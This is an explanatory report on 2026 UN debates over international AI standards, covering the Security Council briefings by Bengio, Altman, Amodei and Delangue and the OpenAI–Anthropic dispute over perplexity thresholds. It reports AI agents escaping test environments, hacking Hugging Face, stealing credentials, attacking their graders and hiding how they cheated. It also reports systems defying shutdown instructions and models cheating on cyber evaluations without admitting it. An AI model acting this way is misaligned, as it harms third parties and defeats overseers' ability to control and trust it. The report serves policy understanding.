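# Proposals at the UN for International AI Standards, and the Debate over Whether Governments or Expert Bodies Should Control AI

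## How the United Nations came to hear from AI companies

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies addressed the United Nations Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They asked governments for international AI safety standards. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

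A standard here is an agreed specification of what to measure in an AI system, how to measure it, and what result is acceptable. Nobody has to follow it unless a law, treaty or contract requires it. Requests for standards therefore soon raise the questions of who writes them, who checks that companies comply, and who can overrule the checkers. This work could be done by elected governments, by an expert body whose members are chosen for technical knowledge rather than to represent states, or by both together. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

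### What the Council and the Assembly can do

Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, the Security Council can make decisions that every member state must carry out. It can impose economic sanctions and authorise military force. A decision needs nine of its fifteen members' votes. Each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it, but an abstention does not count as a veto. The other ten members serve two-year terms.

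The General Assembly includes all 193 member states, each with one vote and none with a veto. It can make binding decisions about the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, but on other matters it can only make recommendations. It can also create bodies, appoint their members and assign them work, which is how it created the UN's two AI institutions.

These rules matter more for AI than for most subjects because so few countries build it. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so a binding Council decision on frontier AI would need each of them to agree or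 abstain. The General Assembly can act over their objections, but neither country would have to comply.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of advisers, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a worldwide forum on AI governance. Member states took up the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly established both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

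The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a fairly modest role. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. They synthesise existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The Panel does not write or enforce rules, and it cannot make a company hand over a model or a document.

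The consensus of August 2025 broke down when the Assembly came to appoint the Panel's members. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and Guterres recommended 40 people. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the meeting of 12 February 2026, at which the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the associated forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing that person's links to a state-owned bank. In March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria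 Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, four months after its inaugural meeting. Its members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that in laboratory settings some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also described what they called an evidence dilemma, in which officials need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The findings most useful to the argument about standards are that methods for evaluating AI systems are "underdeveloped", that the institutions that could assess them independently are "embryonic", and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. A government without that expertise would have to rely on someone else to judge whether a company had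 met a standard.

The Panel acknowledged that its assessment has limits as evidence. The United Nations (2026) noted when announcing the release that the assessment synthesises other people's studies, that it represents broad agreement and not every member's view on every point, and that a first comprehensive report is due only in 2027. The assessment also contains no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately left them out because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Whether any such body can keep science and politics apart is disputed.

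The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the forum where governments hear the Panel's findings. It meets once a year for up to two days, and companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. Like the Panel, it has no regulatory powers. The first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

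Participants wanted different things from it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first (more computing power, data and skills for countries that have little), whereas most other groups put safety first. Many of the states that would have to approve a global scheme worry most about being left out of the technology, which is relevant when company executives speak of what the world needs from AI governance.

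A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have a somewhat harder task, because the resolution instructs them to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly has not yet provided for any later sessions. It may decide the future of the Dialogue and the Panel in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The Council's meetings of 2023 to 2025

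The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Weapons, cyberattacks by states and other threats to peace remain with the Security Council, which began discussing AI two years before either existed.

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that Secretary-General António Guterres called the UN the ideal place for global standards and welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. The American delegate promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and spoke of working with other states, companies and civil society.

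The speaker from industry was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argued that governments should not leave AI development to companies like his own. He later published the full text of his remarks in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. Companies will go on defining the technology, he said, because they have the computers, the data and the money. He likened what they are building to a kind of labour that anyone can buy at the speed of a computer, and said that whoever sells it will gain political influence. To hold these companies accountable, he argued, governments must first be able to measure what the systems can do. In 2023 they could not, Clark said, because there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, so developers knew more than the officials who might regulate them. He warned that without investment in testing, governments risked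 regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator.

Like every company speaker at the Council, Clark had a stake in the matter. But the Panel, whose members come from many countries and fields, reached much the same view of testing three years later.

In 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another Council meeting on AI. By the next one, on 24 September 2025, the American position had hardened. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea presided, and the briefers were Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also asked governments for research into verification, meaning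 ways to check that a developer has done what it agreed to do, without taking its word for it. He said countries that do not trust one another would need verification before any agreement could work, as they had with nuclear weapons.

Choi was instead concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and she urged governments to fund smaller systems and shared infrastructure so that others could take part. Several African leaders raised related concerns. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm a few countries and private companies could do with such power over AI.

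*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) identifies the American delegate as Michael Kratsios, Trump's assistant for science and technology. Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. China's representative urged countries to reach a consensus on global governance. None of the three meetings produced a binding decision.

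### The summer of 2026

Speakers at the Council had mostly described possible future dangers until July 2026, when one of the companies reported an actual case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a system of autonomous AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, broke into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents collected credentials and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, but it did not yet know whose model the agents ran on.

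The AI agents behind the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's. The company said so within days and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, and ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* explains that the company ran the test without certain restrictions that normally hold models back from high-risk activity. No criminal had misused a product, and because OpenAI had not released the agents to customers, a safety rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

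In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident alone cannot establish it. The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the result.

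Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

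The essay drew quick support from Amodei's competitors. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) was reporting on it by 12 September. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed with the call and backed independent evaluators, according to the Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. Altman added some days later that pacing did not mean stopping. He also said that earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with finished models and that the industry now needed tools for models still in development, a point that fits the Hugging Face case.

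Agreement among rivals carries some weight, since each would presumably like to be ahead. But they may be giving up less than it appears, because a slowdown that applies to everyone leaves the leading companies in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A coordinated slowdown also depends on people outside those companies. Anthropic could give evaluators access on its own, but it could not bind a Chinese developer or negotiate with Beijing, and Altman likewise said that the US government would have to help with international coordination. Amodei and Altman both took their case to the Security Council less than two weeks after Day's report.

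## What the AI company leaders asked the Security Council to do

In September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting of ministers on AI and international security. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. One of those risks is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm. A European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*: algorithms interacting with one another might one day trigger a war.

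Days before the meeting, the UN's Scientific Panel had described how OpenAI's agents left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face in July. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, addressed the Council before the three company leaders. Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Amodei of Anthropic and Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video.

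### Bengio and the race between companies

Bengio aimed much of his speech at the executives who would speak after him. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He acknowledged that many people think the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

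Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September, had also denied that the warnings were marketing. Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Having just quit, he had less reason than a chief executive to advertise the product, so his account is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

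Bengio disagreed most sharply with the companies' claim that competition traps them. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices the companies make. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman, speaking next, more or less accepted this. He said that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race, had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls to pace frontier AI development. The releases did not break their promises, because both had promised to slow down only if they saw a threat, and each company decides for itself whether it sees one.

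Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests why the promise may be hard to keep. He wrote that people at the company understood the stakes but were locked in a race to get there first, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Bengio is surely right that any company can stop. He and the companies disagree about whether one company's restraint makes the world safer or only puts a less careful rival in front. Rules that applied to every developer would largely remove that excuse, which is probably the best argument for asking governments to act instead of relying on the companies' promises.

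*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest list of what the four speakers requested. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design. Stanciuc's article also says he called for licensing frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission to proceed. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged binding international frameworks. Both descriptions are paraphrases, so the details of what he had in mind are uncertain. Licensing would still go further than anything the executives requested. The Panel's reports cannot prescribe policy, so Bengio can only have been speaking for himself on this point.

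### Altman's case for common standards

Altman told the Council that he largely agreed with Bengio. The two main dangers he described were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports him saying that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

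A condition on training, unlike a rule that applied only at release, would have covered the agents in the Hugging Face attack. But Altman's two statements are not quite consistent, because a strong case for safety can make a catastrophe less likely but can hardly reduce the probability to zero. Altman did not tell the Council who should decide how strong the case must be.

He asked for national and international standards for measuring what frontier models can do, assessing their risks, determining whether safeguards are adequate and preserving human oversight as systems become more autonomous. If countries used the same standards, they could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted fast, accurate reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities.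 OpenAI had published a written proposal on standards the day before.

IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a longer account of the speech from a Chinese technology news site, reports Altman saying that each government could decide how to bring the standards into its own legal system. This makes an agreement much easier to reach, since a state could accept a standard without giving up any power over its own companies. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must shape them, but under his proposal a government could accept a standard and never require anyone to follow it. A developer that disliked the rules in one country could also, at least in principle, train its models in another.

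Altman used his own company's progress to explain the urgency. He said that three years earlier, OpenAI's models could do only primary-school arithmetic, and that a few weeks before the meeting, one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. He added that progress could speed up sharply if AI automates more of AI development, and he urged great caution about it.

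### Amodei's three areas for agreement

Amodei described a similar pace. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports him as saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now writes most of Anthropic's code. He thought another year or two of this trend, perhaps less, would produce something like a country of geniuses inside data centres. He divided the dangers into misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and loss of control. He said both were serious enough to concern the Security Council and not only ministries of economy or telecommunications.

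His requests were more clearly ordered than Altman's. He began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop these weapons by any means, and the Security Council's binding Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to outlaw such work by terrorists and other non-state groups. Repeating the ban for AI would also leave the Convention without an inspection system of its own. A new agreement would matter more if it obliged developers to stop their models from helping anyone develop these weapons, or obliged governments to check that developers had done so.

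Amodei's next request, which bears on that weakness, was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and confirm that others are keeping their commitments. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Verification would be harder, because a state would need evidence about work inside companies in another country, possibly a rival.

Finally, he wanted common global standards for testing models for loss-of-control and misuse risks, and a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter to global security. The notification system was perhaps the most likely of his proposals to succeed, because the United States and China were already discussing one for incidents that reach the level of national security. His three areas did not include the limit on the pace of progress that he had proposed in his essay earlier that month.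 That limit would have been hard to present as something every country could support.

### Delangue on traces and open models

Delangue drew different lessons from the July attack. He told the Council that the more important point was that his company had also used AI to defend itself. The Indian Express reports that the company relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

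He asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing AI incidents, and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, which are records of the steps an agent took. The July attack shows why he wants them. Stanciuc writes that Hugging Face's forensic timeline contains about 17,600 actions over five days, and the company did not at first know whose agents had taken them. According to Arab News, investigators initially thought the agents were looking for the answers to a difficult test. They later found that the agents had obtained the answers within hours and then concealed how they got them, and that they had been probing the platform since May. Early access to OpenAI's records might have shortened the investigation considerably.

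Sharing traces also has drawbacks. They can contain private data, and a full record of a successful attack may teach someone else to repeat it. Delangue spoke of helping the "global community" understand such risks, which could mean anything from sharing traces with a closed group of security experts to publishing them. Altman's secure channels would limit who receives the information, so the two proposals could conflict on this point.

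Unlike the others, Delangue also worried most about the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers may have better systems than defenders, and a few companies and countries may have better systems than everyone else. He therefore wanted wider use of open-source AI tools, which people can obtain, run and adapt themselves, and he argued against keeping increasingly capable systems entirely closed.

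The July defence supports his view, since a less restricted model was more useful to the victim. However, it is only one case, and the same lack of restrictions would help an attacker. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. This makes it harder to address Amodei's concern about biological weapons. If a common standard required safeguards that users cannot remove, open models might be unable to meet it. Altman said that standards should support both open and closed developers, but this does not resolve the problem.

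Finally, Delangue said that human-like descriptions of AI and science-fiction imagery increase public fear and should not drive decisions. Barrot, who was chairing, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

### What the requests had in common

The table sets out the main requests, following the press accounts of the speeches.

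| Speaker | What he wanted | From whom | Would it be binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | A common definition of an AI incident and shared reporting; agreements promoting AI that is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI | Governments | Licensing would be; Yeni Şafak describes the frameworks he urged as binding |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Standards on capabilities, risks, safeguards and human oversight; fast incident reporting; secure channels for warnings | Governments, working with infrastructure operators and technical experts | Each government would decide |
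| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation and verification systems; common tests; notification of serious incidents | Governments of all countries | The ban presumably would be; unclear for the tests and notifications |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; sharing of full agent traces; wider use of open-source AI | AI companies, under global standards | Trace-sharing would be mandatory, under a law he did not specify |

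All four wanted some form of incident reporting, a duty or promise to tell others when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. They may have meant different things by it. Amodei's notifications would cover incidents significant to global security, and it is unclear whether the theft of one Hugging Face user's credentials, which OpenAI later disclosed, would qualify. Delangue's scheme could well include it. The common definition Bengio requested would therefore determine how much of what happened between May and July a company had to report, and how soon.

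The speakers were vaguest about enforcement. In the main press accounts, none of them names a body to run the tests, inspect the companies or punish a developer that failed, and none asks for a binding Council resolution. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that the executives wanted the UN to save the world "by somehow regulating" the technology. Secretary-General António Guterres had been a little more definite the day before. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* quotes his call for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", though he too did not say who would provide it.

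Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate. Britain and France wanted common rules, China called for closer cross-border cooperation, and the United States opposed any new global governance structure. Naming an enforcer would have invited an immediate American refusal. But an agreement on voluntary tests would still depend on the companies' willingness to take them, which is the arrangement Bengio had come to criticise.

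### The choice of speakers and subjects

Three of the four briefers had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic develop and sell frontier models. Arab News wrote just before the meeting that Anthropic's public share sale, expected in November, could value it at about $2 trillion and raise $100 billion, and that OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation. A reputation for safety is valuable to a company seeking investors, and Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's "best track record" for preventing these risks. Anthropic had itself reported four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests.

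Demanding tests can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford them. Altman said that standards should not lock in incumbents, but that promise means little until someone decides who pays for the testing and which developers must undergo it. Delangue has the opposite interest, because Hugging Face distributes open models and would gain from their wider use and lose from rules that restricted them. Bengio does not run an AI company, but he asked governments to promote research into AI designed to be safe, which is the kind of work done by LawZero, the non-profit he founded.

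These interests justify examining each request closely, but not dismissing them all. The case for incident reporting is fairly strong. The companies that asked for it would have to disclose embarrassing failures, and people with opposed views on open models and on the main source of danger all supported it.

The list of speakers is harder to defend. At its first AI meeting in 2023, the Council heard from one company representative, alongside a Chinese academic, and its briefers in 2025 included no company executive. In 2026 it heard from the heads of three American companies and one Canadian scientist. No Chinese developer briefed the Council, although Chinese companies build many of the leading models and any common test would need their cooperation. No one spoke for the countries that have little AI of their own, many of which care most about getting access to it. The executives were worth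 inviting because they know things about their systems that officials do not. But relying on them so heavily lets the companies define the problem that governments are supposed to solve, which is close to the regulatory capture that Jack Clark of Anthropic warned the Council about in 2023.

The agenda also left out many concerns. *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Egyptian news site El Balad, lists other UN worries about AI and security, including disinformation that disrupts peacekeeping and humanitarian work. None of the briefers' main requests dealt with such disinformation, job losses or government surveillance. France had deliberately chosen loss of control as the focus, and a meeting devoted to one kind of risk may get further than one that covers everything.

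Military AI is the most surprising omission. Guterres had warned of "killer robots" the day before, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told the General Assembly that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield. The Associated Press wrote that, for most world leaders, a key question was whether humans or machines should control life-and-death decisions. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot address that question because they deal only with civilian AI. Common tests for commercial models would not settle it either, unless governments agreed to apply them to their own military AI.

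## What an international AI standard would contain

The speakers at the Security Council wanted standards, but none presented a draft. A complete standard for frontier AI would need to specify what to measure, how to run the tests, which results require action, what safeguards developers must then add, how they report incidents, and how outsiders can verify compliance. Companies and governments tried most of these parts separately during 2026, with mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what to measure.

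### Standards, laws, licences and treaties

A standard is not binding by itself. A law binds people and companies in one country, whose courts or regulators can punish them for breaking it. A licence allows a particular company to do a particular thing, so some authority must be able to refuse it. A treaty binds states to one another, and it normally binds companies only when each state changes its own law.

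These instruments often work together. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on how much capital banks should hold. The committee cannot fine a bank, but Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that national regulators enforced the requirements, so they were not voluntary in practice.

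A body can also test AI models without licensing them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models from several companies before release but does not approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It gives its findings to the developers, who decide how to respond.

To see how the parts of a standard would fit together, suppose a developer is about to train a frontier model called Kestrel in a country that has written an international standard into its law.

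### What to measure

Kestrel's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

Existing laws mostly rely on the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This measure is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but the threshold is already out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, often far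 less. Better algorithms now get more from each operation. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, but continued progress would presumably make that out of date too.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring what the training produces instead. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The formula is

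Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Lower is better for both.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token test text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.693, −1.386, −0.223 and −2.303, which average −1.151. The log-perplexity is the negative of that average, 1.151, and the perplexity is e^1.151, or about 3.16. On average, the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 would have a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.87.

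In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave the correct token rose only from about 37% to 47%. A limit based on perplexity would have to be very precise, because a difference of a few hundredths can separate quite different levels of ability.

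Perplexity is attractive as a yardstick because it condenses a wide range of abilities into one number, and models do not reach the top of the scale as quickly as they do on most tests. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki values it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Some earlier evidence supports this idea. Du (2024) found that models performed no better than chance on certain tasks until their loss fell below a specific threshold. But that study held the data, the architecture and the method of dividing text into tokens fixed, and competing companies differ in all three.

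On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommended using it alongside other evaluations.

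OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. But he set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. According to Reuters, cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not specify which safety milestone would allow developers to go further, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

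Suppose governments set the threshold at 0.70 and Kestrel scored 0.69 after pretraining. Kestrel's developer would have to stop before RL and show that its safeguards were adequate, while a competitor whose model scored 0.72 could continue.

### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

That competitor might still end up with the more capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this as the first of three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He praised OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. He also called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

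Loss does not reflect what a model gains from RL. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

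A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was clearly more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper bound. Pachocki had already conceded much of this when he wrote that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

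Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the score. A limit on perplexity would reward them for making their models look worse at prediction, which would cost them almost nothing because customers do not pay for low loss. A developer could change how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, or add other training objectives, and still have an equally strong model after RL. Faking a low score on a test of finished abilities would be much harder, because the developer would have to lie or actually weaken its product.

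The most worrying possibility is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more intensive RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or act against its developer's intentions. Kaplan offered some evidence that larger base models are safer. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This evidence is suggestive, but Kaplan called it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may explain its low score.

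Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because perplexity is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. One model may have to predict in a single step what another predicts in three. Mint's *Explained* notes that scores are useful for comparing models when the test data and tokens are divided the same way. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the companies used different data and units.

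A common test is possible, though. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might later report bits per byte. This measure divides a model's total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on tokens. Companies would still need to agree on a shared text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

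Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI wanted perplexity used together with other evaluations. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than some headlines suggested. The abilities index has a serious drawback, because developers can calculate it only after RL, when a dangerous model may already exist. A sensible standard would measure Kestrel's loss before RL and its abilities afterwards, and would not let a good result on one offset a bad result on the other.

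### How to run the tests

After Kestrel has been trained with reinforcement learning, evaluators need to find out what it can do, such as break into a computer network, and what it tends to do, such as ignore an instruction to stop. The standard would have to specify the test conditions, including the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, the computing power it may use, and whether its usual restrictions are switched off. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails a hacking test when given one attempt may well pass when given a hundred.

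Models also cheat on tests. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions or probed the testing software. When researchers asked afterwards, the models admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is, so someone has to read the test records as well as the score.

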